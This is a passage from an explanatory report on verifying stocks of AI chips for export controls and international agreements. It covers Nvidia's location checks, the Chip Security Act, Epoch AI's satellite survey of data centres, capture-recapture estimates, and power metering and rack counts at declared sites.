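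It is unclear whether anyone will make these comparisons. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. Before the November announcement, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol only if they wanted to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. Jacobs doubted that the original, voluntary version would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to take part. The new requirement partly addresses this, but TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties. A neocloud that already has its chips may have little to lose by refusing, unless it needs more chips or Nvidia's support.

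### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers want to require this kind of checking by law. Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The last approval needed came from Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, on the day of Huang's hearing, according to the same article. The Act had not yet become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

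*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March text, under which the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible at enactment. Eastland's sources say the bill changed little before leaders attached it to the defence package.

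Commerce would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possibilities: inspections of facilities, attestations by companies, and "pings", in which a chip signals its location. They differ a lot in how well they reveal missing chips. An attestation is another declaration by the owner. Inspectors check chips against whatever list they bring, and pings come only from chips that are switched on and connected. All three methods work much better if Commerce compares the results with its own list of exported chips, because it can then identify any chip that no one has attested to, found or received a ping from.

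Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require random or short-notice ones. This seriously weakens the inspection option, because an owner who knows the date can borrow chips from another site for the day or move undeclared ones out of the building.

The Act would cover exports, not the whole stock of chips. As worded in March, it would leave out chips that stay in the United States, so a smuggler could buy a chip there with no tracking mechanism and ship it abroad. Chips already abroad would come under the rule only when someone transfers them. The draft that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes also excluded consumer hardware and edge devices, which process data outside data centres.

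Another provision, which could help without any tracking, would require chip makers to share credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If this rule had been in force in 2025, Nvidia might have had to tell Commerce promptly that Megaspeed was blocking some of its checks.

### Malaysia's monitoring

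In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit and 30 days' notice for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced AI chips of US origin. This creates a record of lawful departures, but a smuggler who declares servers as computer components does not apply for a permit, so the record can't show how many chips have left.

A national ledger of chips could reveal some of those departures indirectly. Suppose that 50,000 controlled chips enter Malaysia, 10,000 leave with permits and data centres declare 36,000. The remaining 4,000 are unaccounted for, even if the customs forms show nothing wrong. Malaysia can count permitted exports from its permits, and its planned disclosure law would provide the number in data centres. It lacks a reliable count of imports, as the trade minister's request for Washington's list of buyers shows.

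### Privacy, security and cost

A register would need only an identifier, a location and the time of the last report. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including, according to Jacobs, power use, how busy the GPUs are, memory traffic and the performance of the connections between them. A cloud company's customers might reasonably object to Nvidia receiving this data, because it could show when they are training a large model. Nvidia's customers install and manage the agent themselves and can read its code, so they can at least see what it sends. Even location alone can be sensitive, for example for a military data centre.

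The security objection is that anything which lets an outsider communicate with a chip might also let an attacker in. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Supporters of the Act reply that it requires neither. The Foundation for American Innovation says the Act only requires chip makers to have a reliable way to verify that their hardware reaches the intended customer. The draft that CSIS examined prohibited features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. Fleet Intelligence also can't switch chips off.

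This answers the objection to kill switches for now, though a location report still needs software that an attacker could target or a dishonest owner could alter. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans to propose licences for operating advanced chips, which each chip would have to verify before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to fear that the channel used for location reports will later be used to control whether their chips can operate. Baker and colleagues advise caution with mechanisms that double as enforcement tools and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

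The industry has objected most strongly on feasibility and cost. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", Newsroom America reports. Trade associations also wanted the technology validated at the scale of a global deployment before the Act took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that this was circular, since validation at that scale requires deployment, and that prototypes already ran on H100 chips. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it but never put this in writing. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain, but it doesn't show that the tool works against an owner who is trying to deceive it.

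Pings would be the cheapest of the Act's options, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology study cited by Infobae. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that Nvidia doesn't charge for its software. Following up on chips that don't respond would cost more, because somebody has to visit them. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published by Transformer, describes the Commerce bureau that enforces export controls as extremely short of resources. If location reports produce thousands of queries and the bureau can answer only a few dozen, smugglers may learn to treat an unresponsive chip as a small risk.

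Nvidia also questions whether the problem is worth the effort. In October 2026, it called the diversion found so far insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae. That comparison counts only discovered cases, and it is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's median estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power.

An AI agreement between rival governments would need a different operator. China would be unlikely to accept a register on an American company's servers, and the United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese one. Each government could instead give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of its full list, which would hide the contents but prevent the government from changing them later. It would then disclose only the entries that inspectors draw at random. This would keep the locations of most chips secret,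 but the two sides would still have to share production totals, since a fingerprint doesn't show whether the list is complete.

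## Searching for unlisted data centres: Epoch AI's satellite survey

A register can show that 40,000 chips are missing without showing where they are, and it may have no entry for chips sold before it began. Inspectors can also test a declared inventory by looking for buildings, since a large cluster needs a hall, a power supply and a lot of cooling. Epoch AI, which also produced the smuggling estimate, publishes a survey of AI data centres. In late November 2026 the survey listed 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the electricity used by computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. An inspector could compare a list like this with a declaration and ask about any site that appears only in the survey.

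### From a news report to a building

Most of the survey's discoveries start with outside information. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media as sources. For example, the researchers learned of new Amazon data centres in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images of it and found buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers find some sites by accident, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same area.

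From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three features: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs, but counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

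Permits provide some of the information missing from satellite images. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a data centre normally needs an air quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and the power of each. It may also include blueprints, an address and the owner's name. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly well below that. Permits also describe plans that may change, and many local governments don't publish the permits. An owner hiding a site would have good reason to file under another name or not at all, so permits are better for checking a declared site than for finding a secret one.

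### From fans to chips at Google's Omaha site

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, in an image of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. Using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it estimated the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

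The next step is

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead is there because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. It should be less than the ratio of the whole facility's peak power to its IT power, which Epoch AI assumes is 1.2 for Google. The IT power should therefore be at least 210.5 megawatts divided by 1.2, or about 175 megawatts. But Epoch AI's directory entry, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 megawatts for each building, and its text doesn't explain the difference. Google may have installed much more cooling than it needs, or Epoch AI may have given more weight to other evidence. An inspector who only counted fans would have arrived at more than twice the published figure.

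To get from power to chips, Epoch AI uses

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × 1.74)

where 1.74 allows for the rest of the server and the other computing equipment. If each chip drew 1,000 watts, a round number for illustration, 79 megawatts would run about 45,000 chips.

Satellite images can't show which chips a data centre contains, so Epoch AI infers the type from the chips its owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. This assumption has a large effect on the result.

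| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Computing capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100-equivalents |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100-equivalents |

Epoch AI estimates that the third building has nearly three times the computing capacity of the first on the same power, because it assumes that the third contains newer chips. If Google refitted the first building with those chips, the site would gain 71,000 H100-equivalents, and satellite images might show no change.

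The third building's start date is also an assumption. The building looked almost complete in the latest images, from mid-May 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that it would be running by the end of June. More than half of the 199,000 H100-equivalents now credited to the site depend on that estimate.

### How far off the estimates can be

According to the product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Further analysis suggests that IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference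 data.

| Margin | IT power at Omaha | Computing capacity, same chips |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 237 MW | 199,000 H100-equivalents |
| Factor of 1.4 | 169–332 MW | 142,000–279,000 |
| Factor of 2 | 119–474 MW | 100,000–398,000 |

An owner who declared 199,000 H100-equivalents at a site like this could have another 80,000 there, and the total would still fall within the narrower margin. Satellite images are therefore a weak check for undeclared clusters inside declared sites, but inspectors can measure the power supply and count racks there instead.

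Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI first took the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power capacity at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing several kinds of evidence helps catch such mistakes. For Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the cooling equipment implied 286 megawatts, the substation 304 and the backup generators 230.

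Horinger also shows how much estimates for Chinese sites depend on which chips the analyst assumes. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* converts 170 megawatts of operating IT power into only 81,000 H100-equivalents, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. The latest Nvidia chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, according to a SemiAnalysis figure cited by Xataka. A Chinese site with the same power but filled with smuggled Nvidia chips could therefore have around 200,000 H100-equivalents, and an analyst who assumed Huawei chips would miss more than half of that computing power.

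### What the 15% figure meant

In a 2025 report on the survey, TechSpot wrote that undiscovered data centres accounted for roughly 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. This reverses Epoch AI's claim, which was that the data centres it tracks accounted for about 15%, leaving about 85% unlocated. TechSpot drew on 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, which quotes the original wording, where "this subset" means the data centres that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), reports that 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered.

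Coverage has grown a lot since then. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, puts it at 26% for the end of March. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts it at 44%, across 86 sites, for September, and the latest estimate, for 6 November, is 45%. Koopmanschap and Barten's July paper applies the older figure of 15% to the March total of 20.2 million, which would mean about 3 million located, but Epoch AI's own count for March was 5.2 million.

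The 45% estimate has a 90% interval of 30% to 78%, so the share that Epoch AI has not located could be from 22% to 70%. Part of the uncertainty comes from the total, because chip makers rarely publish exact sales. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

Coverage is also uneven. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites in September were in China. A verifier checking a Chinese declaration would therefore get much less help from the survey than the global percentage suggests.

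### Why most of the remainder is probably ordinary

Subtracting the capacity that Epoch AI had located by the end of March from the capacity that chip makers had delivered leaves

20.2 million − 5.2 million = 15.0 million H100-equivalents

Well-known companies probably own most of these 15 million H100-equivalents, so it would be a mistake to treat them as hidden just because their locations are unknown. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If they still had that share in March, they owned about 14.3 million H100-equivalents. Even if all 5.2 million located ones were theirs, they would also own 9.1 million of the 15 million, or just over 60%.

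Several ordinary reasons can keep a chip out of the located total:

- It is in an older building. With some exceptions, the survey covers only data centres that began operating in 2024 or later.
- It is at a small site, or in a shared building where its owner rents a few rows of racks. Epoch AI acknowledges that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.
- Its building has no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips without any fans that the cooling model can use.
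- Nobody has installed it yet. Epoch AI assumes about three months between sale and use. If chip makers delivered 3 million H100-equivalents a quarter, subtracting today's working sites from today's deliveries would leave 3 million unlocated even if the survey had found every building.

Epoch AI's coverage grew from 13 sites in November 2025 to 86 in September 2026. Some of the new sites had only just opened, but many were ordinary company buildings that the researchers had not yet covered. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI computing capacity probably isn't used for frontier AI, so much of the capacity still unlisted is likely to be doing routine work.

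This does not rule out a hidden cluster, since one with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.7% of the 15 million. An inspector would learn more by doing the subtraction separately for each owner, because an owner such as Google can say where its chips are. This is harder for chips without a traceable owner. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million held by a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

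### Estimating what two lists both miss

A second survey would allow a different kind of estimate, called capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many items are on neither. Biologists use it to count animals. For example, they mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose one team finds 80 data centres, another finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The first team found 40 of the second team's 50 sites, or 80%. If it found the same share of all sites, its 80 sites are 80% of the total, and the total is

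80 × 50 / 40 = 100

Together, the teams have seen 80 + 50 − 40 = 90 different sites, which leaves an estimated 10 that neither has seen.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. That probably isn't true of data centres, because a huge campus that appears in the news is easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are really 150 sites, of which 50 are conspicuous and 100 are not.

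| | Conspicuous (50) | Inconspicuous (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team finds | 45 (90%) | 35 (35%) | 80 |
| Second team finds | 40 (80%) | 10 (10%) | 50 |
| On both lists | 36 | 3.5 | about 40 |

The lists look the same as before, so the estimate is still about 100 sites, 10 of them unseen. The true number unseen is about 60. The lists seem nearly complete because both teams found most of the conspicuous sites, which made the overlap large.

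Deliberate hiding is a worse problem, because capture-recapture can correct for sites that the searchers missed by chance but not for sites that they could not have found. If the first example had 30 disguised sites that neither team could recognise, in addition to the 100 that the teams could find, the lists would still have 80, 50 and 40 entries and the estimate would still be 100. The estimate would be the same with 300 disguised sites. An owner can also read the published surveys, learn which features revealed other sites and avoid them.

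Badly matched lists cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, released a dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, which an analyst could compare with Epoch AI's foreign sites. But Epoch AI counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometres, while another dataset might list them as several projects. If such differences hid five of the 40 matches, the estimate would rise from 100 to 114, and the extra 14 sites would not exist. Both datasets also use public information, so they would tend to include the same well-publicised sites, which would make the estimate too low. An analyst couldn't be sure which error was larger.

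Two lists from different sources would work better, such as one from satellite images and one from the records of data centre equipment suppliers. Even then, the result would be a count of sites. The unseen sites would probably be smaller than average, so 10 unseen sites out of 100 would probably hold less than 10% of the chips.

### Whether a large cluster could stay hidden

Epoch AI argues that large data centres can be found because it is hard to hide the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. Construction also reveals them. Epoch AI expects the fourth building at Omaha to take 20 months from foundation to operation, as the third did. A satellite that took one usable picture a month would photograph a project like that about 20 times before it began operating.

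Images can also contradict what owners say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane in 2025 showed 35 gas turbines where permits allowed 15, and xAI began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

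In both cases, the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, since even very large ones may look too generic to recognise. The report's author has experience with the method from helping Epoch AI with its satellite analysis. The image-classifier test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe is more encouraging, but searching a whole country is harder because very few of the buildings are data centres. Suppose a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings, five of which are hidden data centres, and a classifier finds all five but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag about 505 buildings, about 500 of them wrongly.

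Inspectors would need some way to shorten that list before visiting suspect sites. Baker and colleagues suggest using records from companies that supply the many specialised components data centres need besides chips. Heat may also help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. HotSat-2, a thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can show details 3.5 metres across, which the Federation of American Scientists expects will be enough to reveal useful features of a building. SatVu, which operates the satellite, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that such images can show when a data centre starts work. This is a sales claim about sites that investors already know. Factories that run day and night also give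 off heat.

A flagged building may also be a data centre that the agreement doesn't cover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that satellites can tell AI data centres from other kinds. Epoch AI is a little more confident. At Horinger, it counted two zones as AI facilities because they had enough cooling for AI work, and left out a third that didn't. This inference is reasonable for a site with a known owner, but it wouldn't be enough evidence to accuse a government of hiding a cluster.

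Recognising data centres by their appearance also assumes that they look alike. Huawei's largest data centre, in the Chinese province of Guizhou, is a group of European-style buildings with a clock tower, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Huawei wasn't hiding it, but a classifier trained on American campuses might well miss it. Someone who did want to hide a cluster could put it underground or disguise it as ordinary industry. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider both more likely than putting one on the seabed. Intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using these methods to look for data centres. None of these sources measures how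 often satellite imagery would reveal an AI cluster that a government was trying to hide.

An inspectorate would also need reliable access to satellite images. During the 2026 war with Iran, American satellite firms cut off researchers and journalists under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort*. Chinese firms released images instead, but an inspectorate checking China could hardly rely on those.

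The argument that clusters are easy to detect is weakest for those spread over many small sites. Companies have trained AI models across multiple sites for several years. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model in more than one data centre, using its own fast network. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. That model was far smaller than the leading ones of the time, so it doesn't show that a frontier model could be trained that way. Still, an inspectorate can't assume that a large cluster has to be in a conspicuous building, because it could be split among several smaller ones.

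This limits how far an empty search can lower U, the largest undeclared stock that an inspector can't exclude. Suppose a satellite search found every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Each undiscovered site could then hold at most 10,000, so ten could hold 100,000, and the search gives no limit on how many there are. To limit the total, inspectors have to go back to counting chips made and sold.

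## Power draw and rack counts at a known data centre

At a declared data centre, inspectors can meter the power supply and count the racks in person, so they don't have to estimate the number of chips from satellite images. Both checks can reveal extra chips, though only inside a known site.

### The energy balance

Suppose an owner declares a data centre with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 700 GB300 NVL72 racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so the inventory lists 50,400. Lenovo, which sells a version of this Nvidia design, gives its thermal design power, the sustained load that the cooling has to handle, as 135 kilowatts (kW) per rack. The inspector subtracts everything the owner declared from the meter reading:

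unexplained power = meter reading − (declared racks × power per rack) − other computing equipment

Say the meter averages 100 MW over a week in which the racks are fully loaded, and the storage, network switches and ordinary servers should use 5.5 MW. Then

100 − (700 × 0.135) − 5.5 = 0 MW

The power reading is consistent with the declaration, but the draw of hidden racks could still fall within the margin of error. A good electricity meter is accurate to well within 1%, so most of the error comes from estimating how much power the declared equipment should use.

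| Error in the balance | Racks it could hide | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 MW (2%) | 15 | 1,080 |
| 5 MW (5%) | 37 | 2,664 |
| 10 MW (10%) | 74 | 5,328 |

If an agreement set the threshold at 4,000 chips, a hidden cluster of that size would fill 56 racks and use 7.5 MW, so the inspector's error would have to be below 7.5%. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold as a buffer, which would require an error below about 3.75%.

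A small error in the power per rack could use up that margin. If the racks drew 132 kW each, the 700 declared ones would use 2.1 MW less than the inspector expects, enough to hide 15 more. Planning figures are even less precise. For the earlier GB200 model, Nvidia allows 1.2 MW for a group of eight systems, or 150 kW each, presumably including some supporting equipment. If an inspector used this figure for the 700 racks and still allowed 5.5 MW for other equipment, the expected total would be 10.5 MW too high, enough to hide 77 racks.

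Metering each declared rack and subtracting the total from the reading for all the computing equipment would be better, because the inspector wouldn't have to estimate how hard the racks are working. If the 5.5 MW for other equipment is uncertain by 20%, an operator could hide only eight racks, or 576 GPUs, within that uncertainty. The inspector would still have to check that no cable runs from a rack's metered supply to equipment elsewhere, since the meter would count that power as the rack's own.

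An owner with many sites can hide extra racks within the error at each one. With 50 sites like this, 15 extra racks at each would total 54,000 GPUs and stay within 2% everywhere. Inspectors can counter this by adding up the unexplained power across all the sites. If the errors at the sites are typically about 2 MW and unrelated to each other, they partly cancel and come to about 14 MW in total, while the hidden racks would add about 100 MW. An error in the figure for power per rack would not cancel, because it would shift the result at every site in the same direction.

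### Capacity, average draw and peak draw

Power capacity is the most that a site's electrical equipment can deliver. Average draw is the energy used over a period divided by the period's length, and peak draw is the highest level reached during that period. Only capacity limits how many chips can run at full power at once. A supply of 100 MW can run about 740 racks, or 53,280 GPUs, if nothing else uses it.

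A data centre can hold more chips than its power supply could run at full power, because chips that are switched off use no power and the owner can run the others below full power. If each rack used only 100 kW, the same supply could run 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip's power use rises faster than its speed as its clock rate goes up. Slowing the chips therefore cuts their power use by a larger proportion than their speed, and the 1,000 slower racks could well do more work than 740 at full power.

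The inspector should also avoid estimating the number of racks from the capacity of their power shelves. A GB300 rack has six or eight power shelves, according to Lenovo, and each can supply 33 kW. Together they can supply 198 or 264 kW to a rack designed to use 135 kW, so dividing the shelves' total capacity by the power per rack would give far too many racks.

Average power draw shows roughly how much equipment is running, but only if the inspector knows how heavily it is loaded. At 80% of their design power, the 700 declared racks would use 75.6 MW instead of 94.5 MW. An owner who claimed they were fully loaded could use the other 18.9 MW to run 140 hidden racks, with 10,080 GPUs, and the total reading would match the claim. Uncertainty about load is by far the largest source of error in the example, and the main reason to meter racks individually.

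Peak draw depends too much on timing to be a good basis for counting racks. Lenovo puts the peak for one rack at up to 155 kW, so 700 racks that peaked together would briefly need 14 MW more than their design power. Scher and Thiergart mention in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that power use across the data centre swung by tens of megawatts while Meta was training its Llama 3.1 model.

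Newer equipment keeps some of these peaks from reaching the grid. Nvidia measured a power shelf in a GB200 rack training a language model and found that power supplies with built-in energy storage cut peak grid demand by 30%. This storage shifts power use by only moments, so it should barely change an average over several days.

### Mixed equipment

Scher and Thiergart call comparing expected and actual power draw "power accounting". They consider it difficult if a data centre mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

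Newer chips can do much more computing on the same power, as in the estimates for Google's Omaha site. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW each. An owner could declare 7,700 H100s, which draw 10 MW, and secretly replace them with 74 GB300 racks that draw the same power. The meter reading would not change and the number of chips would fall to 5,328, but the site's computing capacity would rise a lot. Scher and Thiergart estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, so chips two years newer would do about 2.6 times as much work on the same power.

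An inspector may not know how much power ordinary servers should use. If an owner attributes 10 MW to web hosting that needs only 8 MW, the other 2 MW is enough for 15 hidden racks. Cooling adds a similar error if the only meter is for the whole building. Suppose the declared equipment draws 100 MW, and the inspector assumes that the building uses 1.2 times its IT power when the true ratio is 1.18. The inspector would expect a total of 120 MW, but the declared equipment and its cooling would use only 118 MW, and the owner could run about a dozen hidden racks on the difference.

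Unexplained power draw can easily have an innocent cause. The owner may have added storage servers since the declaration, or the racks may be running closer to their peak than the inspector assumed. The inspector can usually find the cause by metering each circuit separately and tracing the one with the surplus to whatever it supplies. A locked room on that circuit would be much stronger evidence of concealment than the surplus itself.

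### Power that grid records miss

A meter on the grid connection doesn't register power generated on site. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis draws 150 MW from the grid, according to *We can't manage what we can't measure*, an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Before the site had its full grid connection, xAI made up the difference with unpermitted gas turbines, which were visible in aerial photographs. An estimate of the number of chips based on grid records from that period would have been too low. xAI was short of grid power and wasn't hiding a cluster, but another owner could use turbines to hide one.

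Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could monitor another country's data centres with grid data obtained by espionage, or with its own measuring devices. They warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. An owner could also evade this monitoring by putting the data centre inside a power plant, where its electricity might never pass through the public grid. Scher and Thiergart think large-scale covert generation may be possible, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

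Grid operators may have little useful data even on data centres that nobody is hiding. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) reports that US grid operators lack real-time consumption profiles for data centres, and proposes a registration scheme that would compel developers to provide them. An inspectorate would need a similar scheme before it could check declarations against grid records.

Inspectors can look for generators, fuel tanks and gas pipes. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking for hidden power cables and comparing the metered power with the heat the site gives off. The comparison works because practically all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, whether it comes from the grid or from a generator. For example, Nvidia lists the power consumption of its DGX B300 server as 14.5 kW and its maximum heat output as 49,476 BTU per hour, which is the same amount in different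 units.

Liquid carries away about 90% of the heat from a GB300 rack, or 121.5 kW. If the liquid is water and warms by 10°C, it has to flow at about 2.9 litres a second. An inspector can therefore calculate how much power the equipment is using by measuring the flow and temperatures in the main cooling pipes. An error of 0.2°C in the 10°C rise would change the result by 2%, so this method is no more precise than the energy balance. However, it would include the power used by racks on a hidden generator if they shared the cooling system.

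### Counting racks and chips

For a physical count, the inspector takes a floor plan, visits every hall and records the type of rack at each position. According to Lenovo, a GB300 rack has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each. The inspector can open a random sample of racks, check that all the trays are there and compare the chips' identifiers with the inventory.

The type of rack matters as much as the number. Nvidia also sells GPUs of this generation in servers of eight, and its *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a layout with four of these servers in a rack that uses about 56 kW. Such a rack holds 32 GPUs, compared with 72 in a GB300 rack. An inspector who mistook 50 GB300 racks for this type would miss 2,000 GPUs. A meter reading should reveal the mistake, because the 50 racks would use 6.75 MW instead of the expected 2.8 MW.

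Some chips will be in storerooms. For customers who want repairs by the next business day, Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays on site equal to 2% of the order. For 12,600 trays in 700 racks, that is 252 spare trays containing 1,008 GPUs. These chips draw no power and aren't in any rack, so both the meter and a count limited to the halls would miss them. They could also be missing from the inventory for innocent reasons, if whoever compiled it listed only installed equipment.

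The inspector can also compare the number of network connections expected from the declared racks with the number of occupied ports on the network switches. Nvidia lists 72 ports for its fastest network on each GB300 system, one per GPU, so 700 racks have 50,400 connections if every port is in use. Fifteen hidden racks connected to the same network would need up to 1,080 more. But if they had their own switches and worked separately, the declared network would look complete.

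Scher and Thiergart consider it highly feasible to check the number and identity of chips, and think checks could start in less than a year. Their high rating means that they know of no major technological obstacle, but it assumes political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They have low confidence in most of their ratings. Getting permission to enter would probably take longer than preparing to count. They suggest cameras in the halls and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves, to keep a count from going out of date as Nvidia's count at Megaspeed may have done.

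### Looking for rooms that aren't on the plan

A rack count covers only the rooms the inspector knows about. Baker and colleagues suggest adopting the IAEA's practice of design information verification, in which inspectors check a facility's layout against its declared design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or piping.

A room hiding undeclared chips at a data centre could be small. Fifteen racks, each about 60 centimetres wide, fit in a row nine metres long, so an ordinary storeroom might be large enough, and a comparison of floor areas could easily miss it. Inspectors would be more likely to notice the cables and cooling pipes for 2 MW of equipment, because a storeroom doesn't need either. Ideally, they would visit before walls and ceilings cover the cables and pipes.

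Inspectors should get the drawings from the builder and the electrical contractor as well as the owner, because the owner could leave a room off the plan. In a finished building, inspectors would have to measure the rooms from inside and outside and trace the cables from the substation to each hall, which is slower and less reliable. They would also need to come back after any renovation.

Design checks are especially useful because the meter and the count can miss the same chips.

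| Where the extra chips are | Energy balance | Rack count |
|---|---|---|
| Extra racks in a declared hall | Shows them if they exceed the error | Shows them |
| A hidden room on the metered supply | Shows them if they exceed the error | Misses them |
| Spare trays in a storeroom | Misses them | Shows them if inspectors check storerooms |
| Newer chips in racks declared as older ones | Misses them if the power is the same | Shows them if inspectors open the racks |
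| A hidden room with its own generator | Misses them | Misses them |

If inspectors accept the owner's description of a rack without opening it, they may get both the number of GPUs and the expected power draw wrong, and the rack count and power reading may still appear to agree. Continuous metering would help against an owner who removes undeclared racks before an announced visit, because inspectors would see a sudden drop of 2 MW in the record the day before.

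### Sensors that check what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues propose a more detailed use of power measurements. They would attach analog sensors, which record quantities such as power draw and temperature, to the equipment in declared clusters. The purpose is to check that declared work accounts for everything the declared chips do, so the sensors wouldn't directly reveal unlisted chips. There are three ways to use the data:

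- Count the hours that the chips were active and compare them with the hours that the declared work should have taken if the software ran efficiently.
- Estimate from the power draw how many calculations the chips did, and compare that with the number the declared work required.
- Compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

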